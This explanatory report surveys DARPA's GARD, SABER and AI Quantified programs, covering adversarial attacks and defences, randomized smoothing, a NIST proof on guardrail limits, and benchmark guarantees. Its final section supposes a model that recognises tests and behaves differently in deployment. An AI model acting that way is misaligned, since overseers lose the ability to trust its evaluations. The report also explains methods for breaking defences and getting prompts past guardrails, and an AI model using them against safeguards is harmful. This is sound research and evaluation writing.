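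A general guarantee of robustness was never likely. Vassilev and colleagues contrast machine learning with modern cryptography, which often relies on methods proved secure under stated conditions. Widely used learning algorithms have no comparable proofs, and researchers have begun to prove limits on what common defences can achieve. In June 2026 NIST (2026) announced a proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. NIST presented it as support for a security model based on continuous monitoring and updating, similar to Neema's continual assurance.

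Siegelmann wanted machine learning that could not be deceived, but her model for GARD's defences, the immune system, was more modest. In the comparison DARPA quoted, the immune system identifies an attack, defeats it and remembers it so that it can respond better next time. An immune system often has to be infected before it learns to resist a disease, and a military vehicle may not survive the first deception it would need to learn from.

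## How much robustness the defences achieved

GARD's teams had two ways to show that a defence works. Empirical robustness is accuracy measured against the attacks that evaluators tried, while certified robustness is accuracy proved to hold against every attack within a stated limit. Suppose a defended network still classifies 550 of 1,000 images correctly after an attack, and a proof guarantees correct answers on 400 of them. Its empirical robustness is 55 percent and its certified robustness is 40 percent. Accuracy against the best possible attack within the limit lies between the two, because a better attack could lower the 55 percent, but not below 40.

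GARD published tools and some test results, but no known public report gives its defence teams' final scores. Most of the best evidence on what defences can achieve comes from research outside the program.

### Defences that failed when evaluators adapted

Defences' measured robustness has often fallen sharply when researchers tried new attacks. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) lists seven defences from a single machine-learning conference that year that Athalye and other researchers had already broken. The seven relied on quite different ideas. For example, one compressed the image before classifying it, and another added randomness.

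Many failures of this kind occur because the defence prevents the usual attack from calculating a useful gradient. The gradient shows how the network's output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, and the attack moves every pixel in the harmful direction. Suppose a defence first rounds each pixel to one of ten brightness levels. Rounding usually removes a slight change, so the gradient is zero and gives the attack no direction. The defence scores well, although the harmful images still exist. An evaluator who knows about the rounding can calculate the direction as if there were no rounding, then test the altered image with the rounding in place.

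Randomness can mislead evaluators in a similar way. If the network changes its behaviour at random on every run, a direction calculated from one run may not work on the next. Averaging over many runs gives a direction that works on most of them.

*A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) describes an attack on a defence that a leading security conference had accepted, even though the developers' evaluation skipped the averaging step in a published checklist. The attacker first practised on 100 models, each with its own random settings, and then attacked the developers' official models. Accuracy fell to 0 percent, and 92 percent of the attacks produced the label the attacker had chosen. Each pixel could change by up to a quarter of the range from black to white, which a person would usually notice, so the result provides little evidence about invisible changes.

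Adversarial training has held up better. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) called it the most successful empirical defence up to then.

### What GARD built

GARD tried to make thorough evaluation easier. DARPA (2021) released four resources, which serve different users:

- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a software library for developers. It contains attacks to try on their own systems and defences to build into them.
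- Armory is a testbed for people who evaluate systems. It runs a defence against known attacks in set scenarios, and testers can alter a scenario to see whether the result holds.
- APRICOT is a dataset for research on adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that mislead an object detector when they appear in a scene.
- Google's self-study material contains "test dummies", defences with known flaws that represent common ideas. Researchers practise on them by finding the flaws.

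The self-study material addresses the problem with the seven broken defences most directly.

Draper, GARD's second manager, did not think anyone could devise a single defence that would be "perfect forever". In the Open Source Initiative podcast interview *How to secure AI systems*, he said he expected researchers to develop a defence when a new attack appeared, which everyone using ART could then adopt quickly. This is a sensible plan for software that developers can update, but it helps less with a vehicle that encounters the new attack before receiving the update.

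Draper also said that practice was ahead of theory, and that machine learning had nothing yet like the way cryptographers relate a key's length to the security it provides.

### The published evaluations

GARD appears to have held at least seven rounds of evaluation, since Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of armory-testbed* lists a version of Armory "for Eval 7". The public documentation gives results for baseline defences, which the evaluators supplied for comparison. These results help show how difficult the scenarios were, but they do not measure the defences that DARPA paid the research teams to develop.

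In one scenario, Armory tests a network that sorts aerial photographs into 45 types of scene. Without an attack or a defence, the network is right 93 percent of the time. Adding the same noise pattern to every photograph lowers this to 6 percent, and adding one patch lowers it to 23 percent. To meet GARD's DFOM goals against the noise pattern, a defence would have to raise accuracy to 32 percent in the first phase, 67 percent in the second and 89 percent in the third.

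There are also published results for other scenarios with the baseline defence in place. Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* covers object detection in a simulated street, and its *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation* covers speech recognition. The detection scores in the table are mean average precision on a scale of 0 to 100, a standard measure that rewards finding objects and penalises false detections. The speech scores are 100 minus the percentage of word errors. The last column applies DARPA's DFOM formula to these scores.

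| Task | Attack and its limit | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, baseline defence | DFOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street objects, colour and depth cameras | Patch; 1,000 steps of search; depth altered by up to 3 m | 90 | 50 | 57 | 0.18 |
| Street objects, colour camera | Patch; 2,000 steps of search | 76 | 68 | 66 | −0.25 |
| Speech | Kenansville attack; one-hundredth of the speech's power | 90 | 73 | 64 | −0.53 |
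| Speech | Gradient attack; one-hundredth of the speech's power | 90 | 54 | 47 | −0.19 |

None of these baselines meets even the first-phase goal of 0.3, and three of them make the network worse. The one positive result comes from a test set of only 20 examples, so it is weak evidence of a benefit. In that test, the patch raised false detections from 1 to about 23 per image, and the defence reduced them only to about 14. A vehicle that falsely detects 14 objects per image would probably trigger its fallback almost continuously.

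The baseline defence for both the aerial photographs and the street scenarios is JPEG compression, which shrinks image files by discarding fine detail. This can remove faint noise, but much of a patch survives because it is a large, bold pattern.

A related scenario tests patches of several sizes. According to Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation*, the stronger of two attacks achieved the attacker's aim 99 percent of the time, both with and without the baseline defence. Even the small patches succeeded 97 percent of the time. The weaker attack succeeded 56 percent of the time without the defence and 61 percent with it.

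These results also cause a problem for DIBD, GARD's other measure. DIBD divides the new defence's gain by the baseline's. If the baseline makes matters worse, its gain is negative, so even a perfect defence gets a negative score. Against the Kenansville attack, for example, a perfect defence would have a DIBD of 17 / (−9), or about −1.9, whereas the goal for sound was 100. The evaluators would need a different baseline to use DIBD there.

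### A proved radius

Randomized smoothing can give almost any image classifier certified robustness. Earlier researchers had proposed the method, and Cohen and colleagues proved the strongest guarantee that the classifier's votes on noisy copies of an image can support.

The software makes many copies of an image and adds different random noise to each one. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. The network classifies every copy, and the most common answer wins. If p is a lower bound on the probability that the network gives this answer to a noisy copy, and p is more than one half, the winner stays the same for every altered image within the distance

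R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, for example, because a bell-curve variable falls below 1.28 standard deviations 90 percent of the time. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is therefore about 0.64.

The proof is based on the worst network that could have produced these votes. An attacker's change shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies in one direction, and the winner loses the most votes if the network divides the images with a flat boundary at right angles to that shift. If the attacker moves the image by a distance d, the winner's share falls at worst to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In the example, a shift of 0.4 can lower the share from 90 percent to 68, which is still a majority. At 0.64 it can fall to 50 percent, where the guarantee ends. With a real network the winner will usually lose fewer votes, but nobody can know this from the votes alone.

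Nobody can calculate the exact probability for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies. They set p low enough that the certificate has at most a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong. For p to be 0.9, the network has to give the winning answer on about 90,300 of the copies.

The distance R is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. A distance of 0.64 allows an attacker to change one value by 163 of its 255 levels, 100 values by 16 levels each, or 1,000 values by 5 levels each. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. An attacker who spreads the change evenly over all of them can change each by less than half a level, which is too little to see.

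A sticker on a road sign changes the image by far more than this limit. Suppose it covers 50 by 50 pixels in the camera image and changes each pixel's red, green and blue values by 100 levels. That alters 7,500 values, so the distance is √7,500 × 100/255, or about 34, more than 50 times the proved radius. More noise would not solve the problem. With 100,000 copies, R cannot exceed about 3.8σ even if every vote agrees, so covering the sticker would take a σ of about 9. That is nine times the whole range from black to full brightness, and it would leave no trace of the sign. Dimming the whole image by a tenth of the range, as dusk might, is a distance of about 39, which is also too large to cover.

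Researchers have developed other certificates specifically for patches. These typically work by classifying versions of the image with different parts covered, and they require a limit on the patch's size. A guarantee against one kind of change does not cover other kinds, so its usefulness depends on the chosen limit as well as the proof.

Smoothing also costs accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues obtained these results:

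| Radius | Images classified correctly with a certificate | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Larger radii need more noise, which makes it harder for the network to recognise the objects.

Certifying one of these images took 110 seconds, but a camera that takes 10 frames a second allows only a tenth of a second for each. The software can instead classify an image from 100 copies in 0.15 seconds, without calculating the radius. It then gives no answer for 12 percent of ordinary images because the vote is too close, and an attacker can make this happen more often. A vehicle would probably have to use its fallback each time, so an attacker could still stop the mission without causing a wrong answer.

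The certificate shows only that small changes to the input cannot alter the network's answer, so a network that mistakes a bus for a truck can still receive a certificate for "truck". The evaluators knew the right labels and could exclude wrong answers from the figures in the table, but nobody has these labels when the network is in operation.

### Scores on public benchmarks

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that compares defences under a standard set of strong attacks. Its best-known task uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and lets the attacker change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues reported 74 percent accuracy under these attacks, about 3 points above the previous record. Ordinary networks score nearly 100 percent on the same photographs when there is no attack.

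If the attack reduces an undefended network's accuracy to almost zero, as it typically does, 74 percent corresponds to a DFOM of roughly 0.75. This is above GARD's second-phase goal and well below its final goal of 0.95. But GARD required image datasets on the scale of ImageNet, which are harder than CIFAR-10.

Bartoldson and colleagues also predicted that larger networks and more data would raise the accuracy only slowly, to a limit of about 90 percent. They estimated that human accuracy levels off at about the same point, because some altered photographs no longer clearly show the original object. If they are right, a DFOM of 0.95 is unattainable on this task, and part of the remaining gap is due to the altered photographs rather than the network.

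Certified scores have improved more. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues used an image generator to clean each noisy copy of an ImageNet image before classifying it, and certified 71 percent of images at radius 0.5, compared with 49 percent in 2019. Later work may have surpassed these 2022 and 2024 figures by October 2026. The figures are also not directly comparable, because the two tasks use different photographs and different measures of the attacker's changes.

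### Whether adversarial examples are inevitable

Shafahi and colleagues asked whether so many defences had been broken because of a mathematical limit. Their proof relies on the fact that, in a space with many dimensions, any region that fills half the space has nearly all the rest close to it. On an ordinary globe, the northern hemisphere and a strip one-tenth of a radius wide just south of the equator cover 55 percent of the surface. On a sphere in 1,000 dimensions, half the surface and a strip of the same width beside it cover at least 99.6 percent.

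An image classifier divides such a space into regions, one for each label. If the region labelled "bus" fills no more than half the space, the other labels fill at least half. Nearly every point in the space then either has one of those other labels, which would be wrong for a bus, or is a short distance from a point that does.

Real images don't lie on a sphere, so the main theorem concerns a cube in which each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. For a random image of a class, the chance that the classifier gets it wrong, or that a change of size ε or less will make it do so, is at least

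1 − U × exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

where U measures how densely the class's images crowd together. If they were spread evenly over the whole cube, U would be 1, and at ε = 1 the chance would be at least 99.97 percent. Such images would look like random static.

Photographs of buses occupy a tiny part of the cube, so their U is enormous, though nobody knows its value. If U were 10¹⁰⁰⁰, a figure invented for illustration, the formula would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 19, 30 times the radius in the smoothing example. The theorem is therefore compatible with good defences against small changes, including the certified results on ImageNet.

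Shafahi and colleagues tested whether the number of pixels or the variety of the images makes a classifier harder to defend. They enlarged pictures of handwritten digits to 3,136 pixels and compared a classifier for them with one for CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 pixel values and the same number of classes, ten. The photograph classifier was far easier to fool, even after adversarial training. This suggests that varied images are harder to defend than simple ones, and that the number of pixels matters less than many researchers had assumed. The result is weaker evidence of a fundamental limit, because better training might still narrow the difference.

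The theorem also applies only to classifiers that label every possible image. It doesn't cover a classifier that can output "don't know", although an attacker could then push images into that category. Even where adversarial examples exist, an attacker may not have enough computing power to find them. Shafahi and colleagues concluded that asking whether adversarial examples are inevitable is "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the images, the attacker's strength and how changes are measured.

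Later proofs rely on different assumptions. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) extends bounds that hold even for a classifier with no errors on unaltered images. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that adversarial examples exist for convolutional networks with random weights. Training changes the weights, so this result is weak evidence about what a well-trained defence could do.

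### The proof about guardrails

The 2026 proof from NIST concerns language models. Their guardrails are rules and filters that block forbidden requests, and attackers try to write prompts that get past them. Apostol Vassilev concluded that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every such prompt. He set out the argument in a preprint, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), and a journal published it in May 2026.

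The argument adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. A checker is a program that confirms a statement only if the statement has a valid proof. The argument uses the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits", for some number n. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, but there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because adding harmless words to one produces another. The statement is therefore true of some forbidden prompts.

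Now suppose a short program searches through forbidden prompts and possible proofs until the checker confirms the statement for some x, then outputs x. The program consists of a fixed part and the number n, which takes few bits to write down (a million needs only 20). For a large n, the program is much shorter than n bits, yet it outputs a prompt that no program this short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never confirm the statement, although it is true.

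This doesn't seem enough to support the conclusion about guardrails. The unprovable statement is about the length of programs, and a guardrail can block a prompt without proving it. A finite guardrail can keep out everything forbidden by blocking every prompt, or by accepting only 1,000 questions whose answers people have already checked. Either approach would make the system much less useful, which suggests that the difficulty is to block all forbidden requests while allowing most legitimate ones, a trade-off that Vassilev's theorem doesn't measure.

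Real systems also limit prompt length, and the version of the theorem that covers them has a gap. In one of its two cases, the statement about program length is false for every forbidden prompt. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied in that case because the checker doesn't confirm the statement, but a checker that doesn't confirm a false statement hasn't missed a true one.

The proof also gives no method for finding a successful prompt and no estimate of how long a search would take, as Vassilev acknowledges. It covers text prompts, not stickers or camera noise.

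His practical advice has better support from experience. He cites a 2025 study in which prompt attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. He recommends that organisations keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails against each one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover when an attack works. The aim is to make a successful attack too expensive for the attacker. This goal is much more modest than a guarantee, and resembles Draper's plan for distributing defences through ART.

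### The transfer and SABER

In March 2024, Turek reported the transfer of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. According to DefenseScoop, he said the program had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against noise patterns and physical attacks, but he gave no figures. The office could adapt the tools to military needs, and Turek expected it to help spread them through the Defense Department. Military testers could then run the same kinds of attack as GARD's evaluators.

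Draper said in his interview that he expected IBM to continue developing ART after DARPA's funding ended, and Two Six Technologies, a contractor, to continue the Armory testbed. Armory now has a successor, a software package called Armory-library.

DARPA's next program, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is about attacking systems rather than defending them. DARPA's *SABER* explains that researchers had usually tested attacks in conditions far more controlled than a battlefield, and that nobody had demonstrated them in operational settings, so the risks to military systems "remain largely unknown". A patch that works in a clean photograph might fail in dust or at an awkward angle, or it might work well enough to stop a vehicle.

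SABER is to build an AI red team that can serve as a model, and a process that the Pentagon can keep using. Its targets are autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years. Bastian (2025), the program's manager, presented it to prospective bidders in March 2025 in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*.

SABER's test systems are harder to deceive than a single camera. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the ground vehicle has colour cameras and lidar, and the aircraft has colour and thermal cameras. A printed sticker that misleads a colour camera may be invisible to a thermal one, so the red team has to consider several sensors together. DARPA also plans to vary how much the red team is told about the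 systems, to find out how much an attacker's access matters. GARD's evaluations also varied this, but mostly on public datasets.

DARPA intended to combine the winning teams into a single red team, so a bidder could specialise in one kind of attack, such as breaking into the vehicle's computers. This threat model is more realistic than GARD's, since a real enemy would choose whichever method was easiest.

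SABER was probably still under way in October 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported in February that DARPA had awarded BAE Systems a $3.9 million contract for the program. No public results from its tests are known, and DARPA may restrict them because details of how to deceive a vehicle close to entering service would also help an enemy.

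## Guaranteed capabilities of generative models: AI Quantified

A chatbot can fail without the attackers that GARD and SABER assume, for example by changing its answer when an honest user rewords the question. DARPA's AI Quantified program tries to predict such failures. On the program's web page, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified*, DARPA hypothesizes that mathematics and measurement can together guarantee when a capability will or will not appear, and why.

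Guaranteeing that a capability will appear is easiest, because a large enough sample of test questions can support the claim. Guaranteeing that it will not appear is harder, because a single unforeseen prompt may trigger it. Explaining why it appears requires a theory that connects a model's behaviour to its design or training, which test questions alone cannot provide.

DARPA's 2024 call for proposals, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified*, describes existing evaluation methods as ad hoc and lacking a rigorous theory. One of its examples is emergence, the apparently sudden appearance of an ability once models reach a certain size. DARPA cites a 2023 paper by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo that attributes the suddenness to how researchers score answers. Suppose that, as models grow, their chance of getting each digit of a ten-digit answer right rises gradually from 80 to 95 percent. If evaluators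 give credit only when all ten digits are right, and the errors are independent, the score jumps from 11 to 60 percent. Someone who measured single digits could have predicted this jump, which is encouraging for the hypothesis. The jump is still real, however, for a user who needs the whole number.

### Three levels of capability

The call defines capability at three levels. The first two examples in the table are invented, and the third is DARPA's.

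| Level | What a theory has to predict | Example | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific problems | Results on untested problems close to the tested ones | Reworded versions of one arithmetic question | 1 |
| Classes of problems | Results across a whole group of related problems, and across combinations of groups | Logical reasoning about contracts written in French | 1, with combinations in 2 |
| Natural classes | Which model design suits a given class | Whether Llama or phi-2 is better at logical reasoning | 2 |

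DARPA divides classes by language ability, type of problem and subject. Combinations matter because most useful tasks draw on several abilities. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 95 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the model completes the task 36 percent of the time. If nobody knows how the errors are related, the chance could be anything from 0 to 95 percent. A guarantee for each step is therefore almost useless for the whole task unless there is a theory of how the errors combine.

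Work on natural classes starts from the problems and looks for a suitable architecture. Engineers choose the architecture, or layout of a network, before training, so a successful theory could save them from training an unsuitable model. The planned test is to pick the best model for a class. It needs many repetitions to be convincing, because a random choice between two models is right half the time.

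### Teams, schedule and the 5 percent goal

In the first technical area, teams led by mathematicians, statisticians and other theorists derive results about generalisation. In the second, evaluation specialists test those results at scale. No organisation can work in both areas, so no team tests its own results.

The program has two phases of 18 months each. DARPA told bidders to assume a start in January 2025, but the known contracts began in May. HigherGov's *HR001125CE017* (2025), a contract record, shows that Kitware, a software company in New York State, won a contract in a competition that drew 13 bids. The contract runs from 9 May 2025 to 9 November 2026 and can be extended to May 2028, which matches the two phases. The first program evaluation comes at the end of the first phase, so it was not due before the autumn of 2026.

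The evaluators were to use Llama, an open language model, and at least one of five others, including the small language model phi-2 and the image generator Stable Diffusion. They would "close" these open models by training them further. DARPA doesn't explain this step, but presumably the theorists would then be working with a model whose exact weights they had never seen, as with most commercial systems.

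For specific problems, a theory's predictions must be within 5 percent of the measured result. This goal is about predicting how well a model performs, so a prediction of 42 percent for a model that scores 40 percent would meet it, at least if DARPA means percentage points.

How hard the goal is depends on which results the evaluators hold back. DARPA suggests leave-k-out cross-validation, which sets k results aside and predicts them from the rest. Suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly and the evaluators split the questions randomly in half. Without any theory, the score on one half will predict the score on the other to within 5 points more than 99.9 percent of the time. The goal becomes demanding when the held-back questions differ in kind from the others, or when the theory has to predict individual answers. DARPA's broader aim of predicting performance in "non-evaluated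 scenarios" requires this harder kind of prediction.

### What a benchmark score guarantees

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. A score of 950 out of 1,000 describes a model's answers to those 1,000 questions. Whether it supports a guarantee about new questions depends on how they relate to the ones in the test.

Suppose the evaluators drew the 1,000 questions independently from one source, such as a large archive of users' questions, and the model will go on to answer more from the same source. The score might be higher than the true accuracy through luck. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the luck. For n questions, the chance that the score exceeds the true accuracy by t or more is at most

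exp(−2nt²)

Setting this to 0.05 gives t = √(ln 20 / 2n), which is 0.039 for 1,000 questions. The model's accuracy on this source is therefore at least 95 − 3.9 = 91.1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. An exact calculation for right-or-wrong answers gives a higher lower bound, about 93.7 percent, but Hoeffding's inequality is simpler and covers answers that earn partial credit.

Like the 3/n bound for runs without a failure, this bound stops applying when the source of the questions changes, but it can be corrected if the size of the change is known. Total variation distance measures the change on a scale from 0 to 1. It is the largest difference, across all possible groups of questions, between the probability that a test question belongs to the group and the probability that a question in use does.

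One such group is the set of questions the model answers correctly. If the distance is 0.2, the probability of that group can fall by at most 20 percentage points between the test and use, so accuracy in use is at least 91.1 − 20 = 71.1 percent. Accuracy falls that far only if the model fails on every new question and the new questions replace only ones it would have answered correctly. If they replaced a representative fifth of the old questions, accuracy would be at least 0.8 × 91.1, or 72.9 percent, even if the model failed on all the new ones.

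### Why rewording breaks the bound

Benchmarks usually contain one wording of each question, but users word questions in their own way. Compared as strings of characters, the two sets of questions may not overlap at all. If they don't, the distance between them is 1 and the bound on accuracy falls to zero.

Grouping all the wordings of a question together makes the distance much smaller, but the bound then holds only if the model treats every wording in a group alike, which is uncertain.

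Evaluators could instead have software reword each question at random and test the model on the new versions. Hoeffding's inequality would apply again, but the guarantee would cover only the software's rewordings. Real users also make spelling mistakes, leave out details and mention irrelevant ones.

Estimating the distance from samples is also hard. If a source contains a billion equally likely questions, two samples of 1,000 will almost certainly share none, so a lack of overlap can't be used to estimate the distance. Training a program to tell test questions from real ones can show that the distance is large. If the program labels 60 percent of test questions and 40 percent of real ones as test questions, the distance is at least 0.2. But the guarantee needs an upper limit on the distance, and a better program might find differences that this one missed. Next year's questions also can't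 be sampled yet.

### Theories of generalisation

The call suggests several kinds of mathematics that could compensate for the missing knowledge about users' questions. Recent papers illustrate what some of them can provide, although none of the research described here is confirmed to have received AI Quantified funding.

Lipschitz continuity limits how fast a model's output can change as its input changes. If a model has a 95 percent chance of answering a question correctly, and this chance can fall by at most 2 points for each unit of distance between two wordings, the chance is still at least 85 percent for a rewording 5 units away. Testing one wording would therefore give evidence about all nearby wordings. However, provable limits for large networks tend to be very loose. A limit of 20 points per unit would guarantee nothing at 5 units. Small changes to the wording can also change the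 correct answer, as adding the word "not" often does, so a model that responded smoothly to every change would sometimes be wrong.

Information theory can prove that a capability will not appear. If a sentence doesn't contain enough information to determine its meaning, no model can reliably recover the meaning from the sentence alone. Suppose there are four equally likely meanings. Identifying the right one takes two bits of information, but the sentence provides only one bit on average. Fano's inequality then limits any model to about 81 percent accuracy. The true limit may be lower. For example, a sentence that rules out two of the four meanings and leaves the others equally likely also provides one bit, but no model can do better than 50 percent with it.

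*A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) tests ceilings of this kind. In one experiment, models had to work out pronouns that speakers can leave unsaid. The theoretical ceiling was 94 percent, and none of the models, including large language models and models that also process images, exceeded it with any of the settings tried. Most of the task was easy because 79.7 percent of the pronouns were explicit. The baseline scored 85 percent, and the large models did not do much better.

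If the models got every explicit pronoun right, the 94 percent ceiling amounts to about 70 percent on the omitted ones, and the baseline's score to about 26 percent. The ceiling was therefore correct but far above what the models achieved. As a prediction of the baseline's score, it would miss AI Quantified's 5 percent goal. Such a limit is still valuable because it applies to any model, including larger ones.

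Other theorists start from a model's loss, the measure of error that training reduces. A language model's loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that comes next. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) proves limits on how much higher the loss can be on new text than on the training text. These limits get tighter for larger models if the training data grows in proportion, partly because the loss varies less in larger models and partly because larger models lose less accuracy when engineers store their weights with less precision.

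This guarantee applies to large language models, but a good average loss doesn't ensure a right answer. Suppose an answer has 100 words and one of them decides whether it is correct. If the model's probability for that word drops from 90 to 30 percent, the model goes from usually right to usually wrong, but its average loss per word rises by only ln(3)/100, or about 0.011. DARPA's call accordingly lists the relation between loss and capabilities as a subject for research.

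A more practical approach compares models by their answers. *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models* (2025) describes one such method, the Data Kernel Perspective Space. Researchers put the same questions to many models, turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and place the models on a map so that those with similar answers are close together. The method needs only the answers, so it works on commercial models whose weights are secret. Collecting answers is expensive, so researchers need to know how accurate the map is when they have a limited number of them.

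The map can spare evaluators from running much of a benchmark. *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (2026) describes how to estimate a new model's score on a whole benchmark from its answers to some of the questions and the stored results of earlier models. If the new model is close on the map to models that scored about 70 percent, its score will probably be similar. Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, extend the idea to models that answered different questions, by comparing their answers to similar questions. They report that their predictions were more accurate than those of baseline methods on two large collections of benchmarks.

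One of Helm's co-authors is Carey Priebe, a statistician at Johns Hopkins University, whom DARPA's call credits with suggesting the use of Lipschitz continuity. This links the research to the program's ideas but is not evidence of funding. The predictions are also about a benchmark, so even a perfect estimate of the score would not show how the model handles questions that the benchmark lacks.

### MAGNET and the role of NIST

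Kitware leads the testing of AI Quantified's theories. Unlike a normal benchmark, its software, the Mathematical Assurance of Generative AI Network Evaluation Toolkit, tests claims about models. According to *MAGNET*, a 2025 workshop paper, a theorist writes an evaluation card that states a claim and its assumptions, and the software runs experiments to verify or falsify the claim. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) compares the card to a contract between developers and evaluators, and values the company's own contract at $3.7 million.

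A card might claim that a model's accuracy on reworded questions is at least 71 percent, with 95 percent confidence, if their distance from the test questions is at most 0.2. The software could generate 100 sets of reworded questions and count how many have accuracy below 71 percent. About five violations would be consistent with the claimed confidence, while 20 would be strong evidence against the claim.

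If the mathematics is right, such a failure means that one of the assumptions was false. For example, the distance may really have been 0.3. Theorists can check the mathematics separately. Kitware's *Advancing the Science of Foundation Model Performance at ICML 2026* (2026) mentions recent work that uses AI to translate theories into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. People still have to confirm that the translated theorem means what the theorist intended. The experiments test whether a real model satisfies the theorem's assumptions, which Lean cannot check.

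Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one, because the next experiment might still contradict the claim. A claim can also pass every time because it is too loose to be informative, such as "accuracy is at least 1 percent," which is true of nearly any useful model. A theory therefore has to be precise as well as correct, and the 5 percent goal tests its precision.

Kitware also plans to generate difficult questions unlike those in existing datasets, some by searching for a model's weaknesses. This is a good way to find where a theory breaks down. But the failure rate on these questions does not estimate the failure rate in ordinary use, because the software picks the questions for their difficulty.

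DARPA names NIST as a close partner in the program. Neither the web page nor DARPA's 2024 announcement describes a specific task for NIST, and the call doesn't mention NIST at all. The call does describe a government team that helps develop the tests and document best practices for judging evaluation methods. This work would suit NIST, whose main business is measurement, but its part in the team is unconfirmed.

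### Results so far

The program's manager, Shafto, gave a progress report in Seoul in July 2026, at a workshop that several participants in AI Quantified helped to organise. He wrote in the abstract of *Combining theory and benchmarks* that current evaluation offers "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment" and promised to review the first year. Neither the abstract nor Kitware's account of the event contains results. The workshop accepted more than 100 papers, but acceptance doesn't imply that DARPA paid for the research.

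So no known public result can be compared with the 5 percent goal. The first phase had not finished, which is a more likely reason than secrecy. Secrecy is less likely here than in the vehicle programs because DARPA expected the research to be unclassified and free of publication restrictions, and encouraged teams to release their software. The starting point was also low. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda, stated that current methods could not give strong assurance about how the most advanced systems behave.

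The call's choice of models may limit what the first results can show. Llama and phi-2 were reasonable choices in 2024, but they are far less capable than the leading systems of 2026. Kitware describes its software as suitable for current, full-scale models, so the tests may include models beyond the original list.

### Updates and agents

A bound on accuracy applies only to the model that took the test. If the developer updates the model, the bound guarantees nothing about the new version unless someone measures how much the two versions differ, which is easy while the old version is still available. For example, if evaluators give both versions 2,000 fresh questions from the same source and the answers differ on 40 of them, or 2 percent, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true rate of difference below 4.7 percent. Even if every changed answer went from right to wrong, the new version's accuracy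 would be at least 91.1 − 4.7 = 86.4 percent. The confidence falls to 90 percent because either bound could be wrong.

Evaluators only need to check whether the two versions agree on the 2,000 questions, so they don't need to know the correct answers. Agreement is easy to judge for multiple-choice questions but much harder for essays. If the old version is no longer available, evaluators can use the map of models to estimate the new version's score from its answers to a few questions. But an update that affects only one rare subject may not change those answers or the model's place on the map.

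Agents are a harder case because their actions alter their later inputs. An agent that deletes a file, for example, will later work on a computer without it. Hoeffding's inequality can still apply if evaluators count whole tasks instead of single steps. If an agent completes 950 of 1,000 tasks chosen at random from one source, each started afresh, evaluators can conclude with 95 percent confidence that it will complete at least 91.1 percent of tasks from that source in the same environment. They cannot use this method for an agent that works continuously for months, because they would have only one run to count.

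Measuring an agent's error rate per step can be badly misleading. Suppose an agent errs on 1 percent of steps when tested on records of people's work, where every earlier step is correct. In use, its first error puts it in a situation the records don't cover, and from then on it errs half the time. Over 100 steps, it makes about 19 errors on average, not the one expected from the test.

Finzi and colleagues use an inequality that allows each item to depend on earlier ones, as words in a text do. Their method therefore doesn't require independent questions, but they apply it to existing text, which doesn't change in response to the model. Stanford AIMS Lab identifies the same gap in its call for an October 2026 workshop on AI measurement. Benchmarks typically assume independent samples, unchanging concepts and passive models, but systems that interact with their surroundings increasingly violate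 these assumptions. EurIPS, a European machine-learning conference, listed reliable testing of models that influence future data among the questions for a 2025 workshop. For now, the most defensible guarantee for an agent covers complete tasks in a stated environment.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can recognise a test could answer carefully during it and differently in use. The bound would still be correct but almost useless. Suppose the model identifies 90 percent of test questions as tests and mistakes 10 percent of real questions for tests. The probability that it labels a question as a test then differs by 0.8 between the test and use, so the total variation distance is at least 0.8. The guaranteed accuracy in use is therefore at most 91.1 − 80 = 11.1 percent.

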